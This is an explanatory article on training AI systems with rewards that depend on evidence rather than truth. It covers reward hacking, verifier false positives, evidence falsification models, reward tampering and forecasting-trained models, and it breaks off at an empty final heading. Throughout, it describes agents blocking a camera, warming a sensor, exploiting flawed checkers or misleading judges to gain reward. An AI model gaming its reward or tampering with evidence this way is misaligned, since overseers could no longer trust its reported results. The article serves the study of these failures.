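# Rewarding AI on verifiable evidence rather than truth, and the incentive to shape the evidence

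## What is the difference between rewarding truth and rewarding evidence?

Developers train many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by reward. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. No procedure can score the facts directly, so the score always comes from evidence about what the system did, such as a sensor reading, a test result, a document or a judge's opinion. Usually the evidence and the facts agree, so the difference does not matter. It matters once an agent, meaning a system that can act on its surroundings, can change the evidence more easily than it can do the work.

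Suppose the owner of a building rewards an agent whenever the wall thermometer reads 22°C. The agent can heat the room or hold a lamp against the thermometer, and both earn the same reward. The owner wanted a warm room, but the reward depends only on the reading. People who bet on the temperature in Paris have had the same choice with a real weather sensor.

Experience may not teach the agent whether its owner wanted a warm room or a thermometer reading of 22°C. If it has only ever heated the room, both possibilities fit every reward it has received, because the room was warm and the thermometer read 22°C each time. The agent could tell them apart by using the lamp to warm the thermometer, and doing so would earn the reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues more generally that an agent may conclude that people were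 satisfied by the arrival of the reward itself, and that nothing it observes can prove this wrong.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on AI systems that cheat over many steps, contains a toy example. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it registers a block going in. If the agent first pushes a second block in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can earn the point several times. A ten-step detour loses 0.1 points and another reward adds 1, so the detour increases the agent's total score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend and would not accept.

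### From event to payment

The same five links connect a fact to the reward for it, whether the reward is a number in a training run or money in a betting account.

| Link | What it is | In the thermometer case | What interference looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens in the world | The temperature of the room | A bettor bribes a player to lose the match |
| Source | The record or publisher that reports the event | The thermometer | Someone warms the sensor, forges the document or plants the news story |
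| Rule | The text that fixes which source counts and what it must show | "Pay if the wall thermometer reads 22°C at noon" | Someone exploits the wording so that a result nobody intended qualifies |
| Judge | The person, program or vote that applies the rule | The program that compares the reading with 22 | Someone buys votes, or hides instructions in a document that a language model will read |
| Payment | The transfer of the reward | The number added to the agent's score | Someone rewrites the score or the ledger directly |

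The resolution is the judge's decision under the rule, and the resolution source is the source the rule names. Shaping the evidence means changing the evidence without changing the underlying fact, as in warming the sensor. Bribing the player is outcome manipulation, because it changes the actual result of the match.

Whether acting on the event counts as cheating depends on the job. The thermometer agent is supposed to change the temperature, while a bettor is supposed not to influence the match. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on designing markets for people and AI agents, recommends that exchanges refuse to list contracts that give someone a reason to cause the event. For the source and the judge, it recommends testing the resolver against fabricated and conflicting documents and keeping trading separate from adjudication.

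The effect of forged evidence depends on what the evidence is used to decide. *Evidence Markets* (2026) analyses markets in which traders submit evidence as well as bets. If an outside authority decides the question, the submitted evidence affects only the size of the payoffs. But when the question is decided from the submitted evidence itself, a trader can move the result towards their own bet by fabricating evidence.

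### Why designers pay on evidence at all

Economists studied this problem long before AI developers did. In their standard model, a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. The principal sees only a result, which is effort plus luck, and has to base pay on that. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, gives further reasons why a contract may not be able to tie pay to effort. The parties may be unable to describe the right action in advance. Even if they can, and the employer sees the agent take it, a court may not be able to verify it afterwards. So contracts base pay on measures that both sides can observe and an outsider can check.

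*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to AI. It describes a reward function as a contract with gaps that are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Some gaps exist because the designer did not think of a contingency, and a more careful designer could close those. Others exist because no available procedure can practically check the relevant facts. The owner in the example could add a second thermometer in another corner, and the agent would then need two lamps. That makes cheating harder, but the reward still depends on the readings.

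### Reinforcement learning and automatic verifiers

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. It trains a policy, which for a language model is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. In the older method for language models, people compared responses, and developers trained a second model to predict those preferences and supply the reward. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces this second model with an automatic check by a program or model called the verifier.

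In each round of training, the policy produces a group of responses to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of accepted answers and lowers that of rejected ones. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.7. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Training can therefore reinforce a falsehood that the verifier accepts if the policy happens to produce it often enough, even without any plan to deceive.

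Verifiers check responses in different ways. An answer checker compares a final answer with a key. An execution-based checker runs a program against unit tests, which are short checks of its output against known correct results. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the whole method "ground-truth verification" and names only one way it can fail, which is that the model finds wrong solutions that pass the check. That failure is possible with most such checks because, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, they test necessary conditions. A failed test is evidence of an error, but a pass means only that the check found none of the errors it covers. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of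 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software repair benchmark. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written, which may not capture the intended problem.

A rising reward during training is therefore ambiguous. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on about 200,000 calls to the verifier of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and the reward rose quickly. The paper lists several possible causes: programs that meet the intended specification, programs that are merely well formed, tricks that exploit the prompt, and changes to the problem that get past the anti-cheating checks. A better verifier helps tell these apart, but only up to a point. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats a perfect verifier as unattainable and cautions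 that agreement with a stronger verifier does not establish that an answer is correct.

### Prediction markets and oracles

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on future events. In the usual design, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance will buy at 40 cents, and such trades push the price towards the traders' combined estimate. Trading on one platform, Polymarket, exceeded $33 billion in 2025, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

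When trading ends, somebody has to declare what happened. Many of these markets run on a blockchain, a ledger that a network of computers keeps jointly. The program that holds the traders' money cannot look up the result on a news site, because every computer in the network must be able to repeat the calculation and get the same answer, and a web page may change between visits. An outside procedure, called an oracle, has to supply the result, and the difficulty of making it trustworthy is called the oracle problem. The solutions Kota surveys differ mainly in who judges the outcome. Chainlink combines reports from many computers, which suits prices and sports scores. The exchange Kalshi has its staff consult official sources. With UMA, which Polymarket uses, someone makes a claim and backs it with a bond, money they lose if the claim turns out wrong. The claim stands unless somebody disputes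 it, in which case holders of a tradable token vote.

Kota also separates forecasting from resolution. A forecaster estimates the chance that something will happen, while a resolver uses the rules and the available records to decide whether it did, which is closer to fact-checking.

The contract pays according to the resolver's decision. A trader who buys 10,000 "yes" contracts at 10 cents each spends $1,000 and receives $10,000 if the resolver decides "yes", even if the true answer was "no". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, observe that incorrect settlement can give people a direct financial reason to manipulate it. The trader is in the same position as the agent with the lamp, except that the trader knows what a forgery is and can plan one from the start.

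### Paid falsehood and unpaid truth

The designer cares whether a claim is true, but the reward depends on whether the evidence supports it. The two can differ because evidence can support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

| | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Reward for real work | Unpaid truth |
| **The claim is false** | Paid falsehood | No reward, rightly |

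A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail to reward a right one (a false negative). If these errors occur at rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, a wrong answer earns an average reward of ρ⁺ and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so a right answer earns J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more on average. Gupta and Joshi report these rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its J is about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J is about 0.50.

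J describes random errors, which training tolerates well. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey reports, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards. Training copes much less well with an error that the policy can trigger at will. Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker that rewarded wrong answers when the word "python" appeared. Accuracy was 85.6% after clean training and 0.6% after training with the flaw. A low average error rate is therefore weak reassurance that falsehoods won't be rewarded, since that depends on whether the agent can find an error and repeat it.

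Failing to reward a correct result also changes what agents do, although it seems a milder fault than rewarding a false one. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. This is harmless when the agent can do the same work in a form the checker can verify. When no such form exists, the agent drops the work. Suppose the owner of the building also wants fresh air but has no sensor for it. Opening a window earns no reward and cools the room, so the agent keeps the windows shut.

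Holmström and Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. A worker divides effort between a task that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure, and effort on either makes effort on the other harder. The more strongly pay depends on the measurable task, the more effort the worker shifts away from the other. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects curiosity and independent thinking. Field evidence in the Academy's paper supports the model. Teachers offered a bonus for scores spent more time on test preparation, with little sign that they otherwise taught more or better. When Chinese factories introduced pay per piece, output rose and quality fell.

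In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI with limited resources and a reward that covers only some of the things a person values. They derive the conditions under which optimising this reward indefinitely drives the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low. The result weakens if people can revise the reward along the way.

The economists' remedy is to weaken the incentive on the measurable task or, in the extreme case, to pay a flat salary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly suggest rewarding a self-driving car less for speed, so that the unreliable reward for cooperative driving still influences its behavior. A flat salary does not transfer well to AI training, because a policy that gets the same reward for every response receives no training signal, whereas a salaried teacher may still like teaching.

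### False, honest and well evidenced

Suppose a thermometer has drifted without anyone knowing and shows 22°C in a room that is at 19°C. An AI system reads it and reports that the room is at 22°C. The report is false, but it is honest, because it matches what the system believes, and it rests on good evidence. A designer who wants to punish falsehood has to decide whether to judge the report's truth, its honesty or the evidence behind it.

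*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for public standards, calls an AI system honest if its statements match its beliefs and truthful if they match the world. It favors truthfulness as the target, partly because it is unclear what an AI system's beliefs are or how an outsider would inspect them. A rule that banned only statements a system believes to be false would also leave a loophole. If the pressure to say something false were strong, developers could end up with systems that sincerely believe it and so pass every honesty test.

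Nobody can enforce perfect truthfulness either, so the proposed standard is narrower: AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Although this standard starts from truth, enforcing it means judging a statement by the evidence available to the system. The report from the drifted thermometer passes because nothing available to the system pointed to an error.

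A standard of truthfulness also needs somebody to apply it. Evans and colleagues describe certification bodies that would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, before and after its release, and adjudication bodies that would rule on challenged statements. If a developer trains a system to win these bodies' approval, their rulings become the evidence that the reward depends on, and the system can gain reward by exploiting their mistakes.

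The proposal acknowledges that every mechanism for evaluating truth will make errors, and that political interests may capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. Its suggested protections include having several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, where no small group is easy to pressure. How much several bodies help depends on how common capture is. If it is rare, each new body is one more that could be captured. If interested groups capture most evaluators, having more of them makes it more likely that at least one stays independent, but the public still has to work out which one.

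## When does it pay to shape the evidence instead of doing the work?

An agent that can shape the evidence will not always do so, because falsification takes resources too. A lamp uses electricity, and a forged document takes skill and time. A simple model shows how an agent weighs the resources needed for falsification against those needed to do the work.

### A model of work and falsification

Suppose an agent can raise a recorded result e by real work, a, or by falsification, f, so that e = a + f. The principal sees only e and pays w for each unit of it. Work costs the agent c·a²/2 and falsification costs k·f²/2. The squares mean that each further unit costs more than the last, as when an agent does the easiest work first and fakes the easiest figures first. The agent chooses a and f to maximise

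w(a + f) − c·a²/2 − k·f²/2.

One more unit of work brings in w and costs c·a, so the agent works until c·a = w, or a = w/c. The same reasoning gives f = w/k, so the false share of the recorded result is f/(a + f) = c/(c + k).

If w = 1, c = 4 and k = 1, the agent does 0.25 units of work and fakes 1 unit, so four fifths of the recorded gain is false. Higher pay increases real work and faking in the same proportion. If the principal doubles the pay, the agent does 0.5 units of work and fakes 2, and the false share is still four fifths.

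For a person, these costs are effort or expense, but for an AI system in training they are anything that lowers its expected reward, such as a penalty for each step or the use of limited computation that could have earned reward elsewhere.

The false share depends only on the ratio of c to k. A more capable agent finds the work easier, but faking may get easier by a larger factor. If c falls from 4 to 2 while k falls from 1 to 0.25, the agent does twice as much real work for the same reward, but the false share rises from 80% to 89%.

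Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, conjecture that there is a capability threshold below which an agent spends all its resources on the task, although it favours the aspects that evaluators measure. Above the threshold, the agent also spends resources on making its output harder to evaluate. They reason that extra effort on the task brings diminishing returns, while the benefit of weakening the evaluation grows with the agent's resources. They do not have a complete proof, and the conclusion depends on how the required effort grows. The small model has no threshold, because the first bit of falsification takes almost no effort and even a weak agent does some. A threshold appears if falsification requires some initial effort, such as working out how the checker operates.

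Wang and Huang prove a related result about tools, assuming that a fixed fraction of the possible pairs of tools creates something new to check. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong. They also argue that one overall score couldn't cover everything, because a single number controls only one dimension of quality. This is less convincing, since the designer's own objective in their model is a single weighted sum. One score would be enough if it tracked that sum accurately, though such a score is hard to obtain.

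### Detection and penalties

So far the agent has run no risk. Once there is a chance of detection, falsifying pays when

gain from falsifying > cost of falsifying + chance of detection × penalty.

In the model, the agent gains w²/k from the best amount of falsification and loses half of that in producing it, for a net gain of w²/(2k). With w = 1 and k = 1, the net gain is 0.5. If the penalty is 5, a 12% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 0.6, which is enough to deter the agent. Doubling w raises the net gain to 2, so the same inspections no longer deter it, and the false share jumps from zero to 80%. A higher reward therefore leaves the false share unchanged when nobody checks, but can raise it sharply when somebody checks and the penalty stays fixed.

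With a yes-or-no question, a single forgery can decide the whole payment. Suppose the earlier trader holds 10,000 "yes" contracts on a question that would otherwise resolve "no". A convincing forged press release costs $500, and there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it and the trader loses a total of $50,000. The forgery costs $5,500 on average and gains $10,000. A trader with 1,000 contracts would gain only $1,000, so the forgery would not be worth attempting. Because the forgery costs the same in both cases, safeguards that suffice for a small market can fail when the market grows.

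Larger penalties deter more, but detectors make mistakes. If honest agents also face a 2% chance of a penalty, falsifying raises that chance only by the difference between the two detection rates, and raising the penalty hurts honest agents too. In AI training, the agent also keeps the full reward for any falsification the detector misses, so the penalty may teach it to falsify in ways the detector cannot recognise.

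### Why the best contract may tolerate some falsification

Suppose each unit of real work is worth 1 to the principal and faking is worth nothing. The principal ultimately bears the agent's costs of both working and faking, because the agent would refuse a contract that did not cover them. The net value is then the value of the real work minus both costs. With c = 4 and k = 1 as before, the net value depends on the pay rate as follows.

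| Pay per unit (w) | Real work | Falsification | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.375 |

If nobody could falsify evidence, the principal should pay the full value of the work, w = 1, and the net value would be 0.125. When falsification is possible, paying that rate is worse than paying nothing. The best rate is k/(c + k) = 0.2, which is also the share of the evidence that is true, so even at this rate four fifths of the record is false. The principal could stop the falsification only by setting w to zero, which would also stop the work.

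Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note in a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that if manipulating a performance measure wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work. They add that, with suitable manipulation costs, the answer matches the one in their main model, which has random measurement error and a worker who dislikes risk. For a single task worth 1 per unit, the best pay rate in that model is 1/(1 + c·r·σ²), where r measures the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. The small model here gives the same formula with 1/k in place of r·σ², so the best rate with falsification is 1/(1 + c/k). When falsification is easy, the best incentive is weaker, as it is when measurement is noisy.

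They also show when it is best to offer no bonus. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, and the job is worthless without care. If the contractor is willing to do some work without extra pay and doesn't mind how to divide it between the two, any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention away from care. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The result requires both the willingness to work without extra pay and the indifference to how the work is divided. A contractor who did nothing without a bonus would do no work for a fixed fee.

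A principal can also leave the pay alone and make the unwanted activity harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for incentive pay, useful when performance is hard to measure. In their example of test-based pay, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to statewide test questions to improve the teacher's own performance rating. In the small model, locking up the exam papers raises k. If k rises from 1 to 16, the false share falls to 20%, the best pay rate rises to 0.8 and the net value rises from 0.025 to 0.1. The principal should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.075 for the lock.

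#### When evidence misleads

Falsification in the small model is wasteful, but it need not mislead anyone. A principal who knows k can work out that the agent fakes w/k units and subtract them from the record. Evidence becomes misleading when agents differ in how easily they can fake it, because a good record may then reflect either good work or skill at faking.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this case. For example, a search engine is meant to rank websites by their true relevance, but it has only a statistic that site owners can inflate. The owners' cost of inflating it has the same quadratic form as the cost of f above, but varies from owner to owner. The more weight the search engine gives the statistic, the more the skilled owners inflate it, and the less informative it is about relevance.

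In their worked example, relevance and skill at gaming vary equally and independently. A designer who ignores gaming gives the statistic a weight of 1. A designer who keeps re-estimating the right weight as owners adapt settles at about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, about 0.59. By their formula, the average squared error is 1.0 with a weight of 1, 0.32 with the re-estimated weight and 0.29 with the best weight. Ignoring the statistic also gives an error of 1.0, so in this example taking it at face value is no better than not using it.

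The best weight is hard to stick to. Once owners have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data are less distorted, and the designer could do better on those data with a weight of about 0.74. But if owners expect this change, they will go back to gaming. So the designer has to commit in advance to a lower weight than the data will seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank in a competitive market may be unable to do this, because rivals that used credit scores fully would make better lending decisions.

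#### Falsification by those who deserve to pass

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives a stranger reason for tolerating falsification. It examines which test leads to the best approval decisions when the applicant can secretly alter what the test measures. One example is emissions testing, where carmakers have installed devices that reduce a vehicle's emissions only during the test.

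Suppose the legal limit is 100 grams per kilometre, approval is worth $10 million to the maker, and hiding each gram costs $1 million. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 100, a car that emits 105 will pass, because hiding 5 grams costs less than approval is worth. If the mark is 90, the maker would have to hide 15 grams, which costs more than approval is worth, so the car fails. The maker of a legal car that emits 95 can still pass by hiding 5 grams. With the lower mark, every legal car passes and every illegal one fails, but only because some makers of legal cars cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that the best tests must induce it.

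The trick works less well as falsification gets cheaper. If hiding a gram costs $50,000, even a pass mark of zero would not deter the maker of a car that emits 101 grams. The regulator can remove the maker's reason to cheat only by letting such a car pass about half the time without falsification. When falsification is cheaper still, the best test also has to reject some legal cars. When it costs nothing, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect falsification. In this analysis, only the correctness of the approval decisions matters. A regulator who also cared about the money spent on cheating, or the habits cheating encourages in carmakers, would have less reason to accept it.

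The idea that a contract with some falsification can beat one with none is older. Perez-Richet and Skreta credit Lacker and Weinberg, who in 1989 studied risk-sharing contracts in which one side can misreport what happened at a cost. Lacker and Weinberg worked out the best contracts that give no reason to falsify, and showed that contracts that do give a reason can sometimes do better. Suppose faking a dollar of insured losses costs 30 cents. A policy that pays 30 cents per dollar of loss attracts no false claims, but it leaves customers to bear most of their real losses. Customers may prefer fuller cover even though its price includes the cost of some fraud.

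### How training selects for falsification without intent

The agents in these models compare costs and gains, but training can produce the same behaviour in a system that doesn't. Suppose a policy falsifies in 0.1% of its attempts and works honestly in the rest, and falsifying earns 0.3 more reward on average. Each training step multiplies the frequency of each strategy by e^(0.1 × reward), then rescales the frequencies to sum to one. The odds of falsifying start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of e^0.03, or about 3%, per step. They become even after ln(999)/0.03 ≈ 230 steps. After 100 steps, falsification still accounts for only 2% of attempts, so an early inspection could easily miss it. After 460 steps, it accounts for 99.9%.

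*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a general rule for such changes, which is also an equation biologists use for natural selection. Let s be how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by the covariance of ω and s, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across responses. In the example above, the first step raises the rate of falsification by 0.1% × 3%, or 0.003 percentage points. A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't target it, as long as responses with the trait tend to gain probability.

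Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. They measured how much wrong suggestions swayed the model, and the covariance closely tracked the changes during training. This confirms that the rule describes changes that have already happened, but it can't forecast which traits will spread, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the training step.

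The rule also implies that a policy cannot learn a strategy it never tries. Language models give some probability to almost any response, so for them "never" usually means "too rarely to appear in training". If training samples eight responses per problem, a strategy with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in a hundred. A model may still come to use that strategy more often because of something it learned on other tasks.

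How fast a rare strategy spreads depends heavily on the update rule. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the update to each strategy's score is proportional to both its probability and its advantage in reward, so a rare strategy gets only tiny updates at first. Under this rule, the example above would take about 16,900 steps to reach parity. Making falsification rare before training starts may therefore delay its spread considerably.

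Geodesic's simulations suggest that the protection is temporary. In one, a policy can solve 80% of tasks honestly, while a hack succeeds on all of them. If the two strategies start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the policy first learns to work honestly, then switches to the hack with enough further training, because only the hack can raise its reward. When the simulation draws random samples, as real training does, the policy finds the hack early by chance in some runs, even from starting points that otherwise look safe. The simulations have three possible actions, and Geodesic cautions that they do not prove that language models behave the same way.

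The process could in principle lead a policy to interfere with the reward system itself. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, another toy model of training, describes a policy that tampers slightly with its own reward by accident. Training reinforces the tampering, and the policy does it more until it does it reliably, without ever needing a plan.

### Is reward hacking just a badly specified objective?

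Some AI researchers think "reward hacking" is a misleading name. In their view, the training process works as it should when it finds behaviour that maximises the reward, and if the designers dislike that behaviour, the fault is in the objective they set. Nobody can list every unwanted shortcut in advance, so patching them one by one will fail as agents get better at finding new ones. These researchers instead propose better institutions around the agent, similar to a legal system, with appeals, confessions, random audits and higher judges.

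The models above support much of this. An agent that fakes w/k units is responding correctly to its reward, and a policy can learn to falsify without malice. Wang and Huang likewise describe reward hacking as an equilibrium rather than a bug that engineers can fix.

The view also explains why impossible tasks are dangerous. If an agent's instructions refer to a file that nobody supplied, no amount of work will succeed. In the small model, c is infinite, so the agent does no real work and all of its evidence is false. A right of appeal would let the agent report the missing file instead. With w = 1 and k = 1, falsifying has a net gain of 0.5, so the agent would do better to appeal if an appeal earned more than this. Rewarding appeals also encourages false ones, so the designer can require proof that a checker can verify, such as a listing of the files supplied. The agent could also state the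 probability that a judge will uphold its appeal, and earn a score that is highest on average when that probability is accurate.

Other parts of the proposal change the other factors that determine whether shaping the evidence is worthwhile for the agent. Random audits raise the chance of detection, and a checker that keeps a record of old tricks forces the agent to find a new one each time. After finishing a task, an agent could also earn a separate reward for accurately confessing to any falsification. Designers would have to keep that reward from reinforcing the falsification, or the agent would learn to cheat so that it could confess.

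But "misspecified" covers two faults that need different repairs. If the building owner's rule is to pay for a thermometer reading of 22°C, an agent that heats the thermometer with a lamp has followed the rule, and the owner should rewrite it. If the rule is to pay for a warm room, checked with a thermometer, the goal is right but the lamp has corrupted the measurement, so the owner needs a sensor that is harder to heat with a lamp. Causal diagrams of reward tampering make this distinction precise.

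The objective alone does not determine what an agent learns. In Geodesic's simulations, policies trained on identical rewards for the same number of steps ended up either honest or hacking the reward, depending on their starting point and on luck. A designer who cannot perfect the reward can still influence the result by changing the model's earlier training and choosing when to stop training.

A disposition learned from a faulty objective can also persist after the objective is corrected. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that reinforcement learning can make models more inclined to seek reward, even against their developers' intentions. *Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation. Reasoning about what the grader will reward may help on many tasks, while a habit learned on one task may help only there, so more varied training would favour reward-seeking. This explanation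 assumes a lot, including that getting better at ordinary task skills does not help a reward-seeker. If it is roughly right, correcting the reward on one task may not remove what the agent learned from the others.

The institutional remedy has the same weakness as the adjudication bodies proposed for truthful AI, which is that an agent can earn reward by misleading the judge. Adding a higher judge helps if misleading both judges is harder for the agent than misleading one. But if the two judges share a blind spot, a forgery that exploits it will get past both with no extra effort.

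## What does an AI learn when it is trained on resolved forecasting questions?

To train an AI system on forecasting, a developer asks it for the probability of a future event, waits, and scores the answer against a record of what happened. The system seems unable to earn this reward by misleading a judge, but if it can act, it might influence the event or the record.

### The training loop

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model questions such as "Will Trump say 'Ukraine' 20+ times during Macron presser today?" The model receives each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, reasons about it and states a probability p. The training program then looks up how the question resolved, sets y to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and computes the Brier score, (p − y)². The reward is the negative of this score,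 so a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

If the chance of a "yes" is r, the average loss is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = r(1 − r) + (p − r)².

A forecaster who cannot affect r controls only the last term, which is zero when p = r. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the real probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

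The training algorithm can undo this property if it divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, as the standard method does. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01 if the event happens, and the forecast of 0.9 scores better by 0.19 if it doesn't, so 0.9 scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal. The forecast of 1 then earns more on average because it scores better nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards false certainty. Turtel and colleagues observed this overconfidence. In their results, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

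Waiting for events is slow, so most developers use questions that have already resolved and hide everything published after a cutoff date from the model. Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 program-generated questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news articles and had a separate language model read later articles to decide the outcomes. Their reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecasting model gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule.

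In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions without fixed options, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Their model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. Its Brier reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. A model that is right a fraction a of the time can average at most a², so improving from 5% to 10% accuracy on hard questions raises the reward only from 0.0025 to 0.01. This helps explain why the Brier reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's probabilities worse, so the paper combined the two rewards.

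In all of this work, researchers supply the model's background material. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions to search the web and read pages itself. Filters removed pages that revealed the outcome, and the agent could not see the market price.

### What the models learned

| Training study | Size of model | Test questions | Brier score after training | For comparison |
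|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.190 | 0.215 before training; 0.202 for OpenAI's o1; 0.151 for the market price |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.179 | 0.247 before training; 0.211 for a model seven times larger |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 265 from Polymarket | 0.254 | 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5; 0.189 for the market price |

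Scores in different rows are not comparable because the questions differ in difficulty, but always answering 50% would score exactly 0.25 in any row. Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every leading model they tested, but both it and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than this constant answer. The test was hard because they had selected questions on which traders were still undecided. The 0.002 gap between the two models is too small to rank them on 265 questions.

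The evidence for better calibration is stronger. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, and from 0.185 to 0.128 in Afifi and colleagues' test. Chandak and colleagues found that better calibration carried over to benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. Afifi and colleagues' agent also learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8.

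### A forecast of the record

In the formula for the average loss, r is the chance that the record says "yes", which may differ from the chance of the event. Suppose an event has probability 0.6, and the record misses it 10% of the time when it happens and invents it 2% of the time when it does not. The record then says "yes" with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.548.

The forecast with the lowest average loss is 0.548. Reporting the event's true probability, 0.6, adds (0.6 − 0.548)² ≈ 0.0027 to the average loss. Someone who knew both error rates could recover the true probability by subtracting 0.02 from 0.548 and dividing by 0.88. But the usual tests do not reveal the error rates, because their answers come from the same kind of record.

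The distortion is larger where the record is poor. If the press in some country misses half of such events, the best-scoring forecast there is 0.308 for events that happen 60% of the time. A model that learned to give that forecast would look perfectly calibrated against the recorded outcomes.

*Future-as-Label* argues that its resolver's mistakes add noise without creating a reward signal of their own, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. This separation prevents a forecast from influencing the resolver, but the model can still learn to predict mistakes that follow a pattern, since it gets the same reward for predicting a mistaken resolution as for predicting a correct one.

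Missing records can distort forecasts too. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions about the following day. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If half of all events happen, but the source publishes only 50% of the "yes" results on time and 80% of the "no" results, then "yes" makes up 38% of the questions that remain (0.25 out of 0.65). A model trained on those questions can be expected to forecast 38% instead of 50%.

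### What a forecaster could gain by fixing the result

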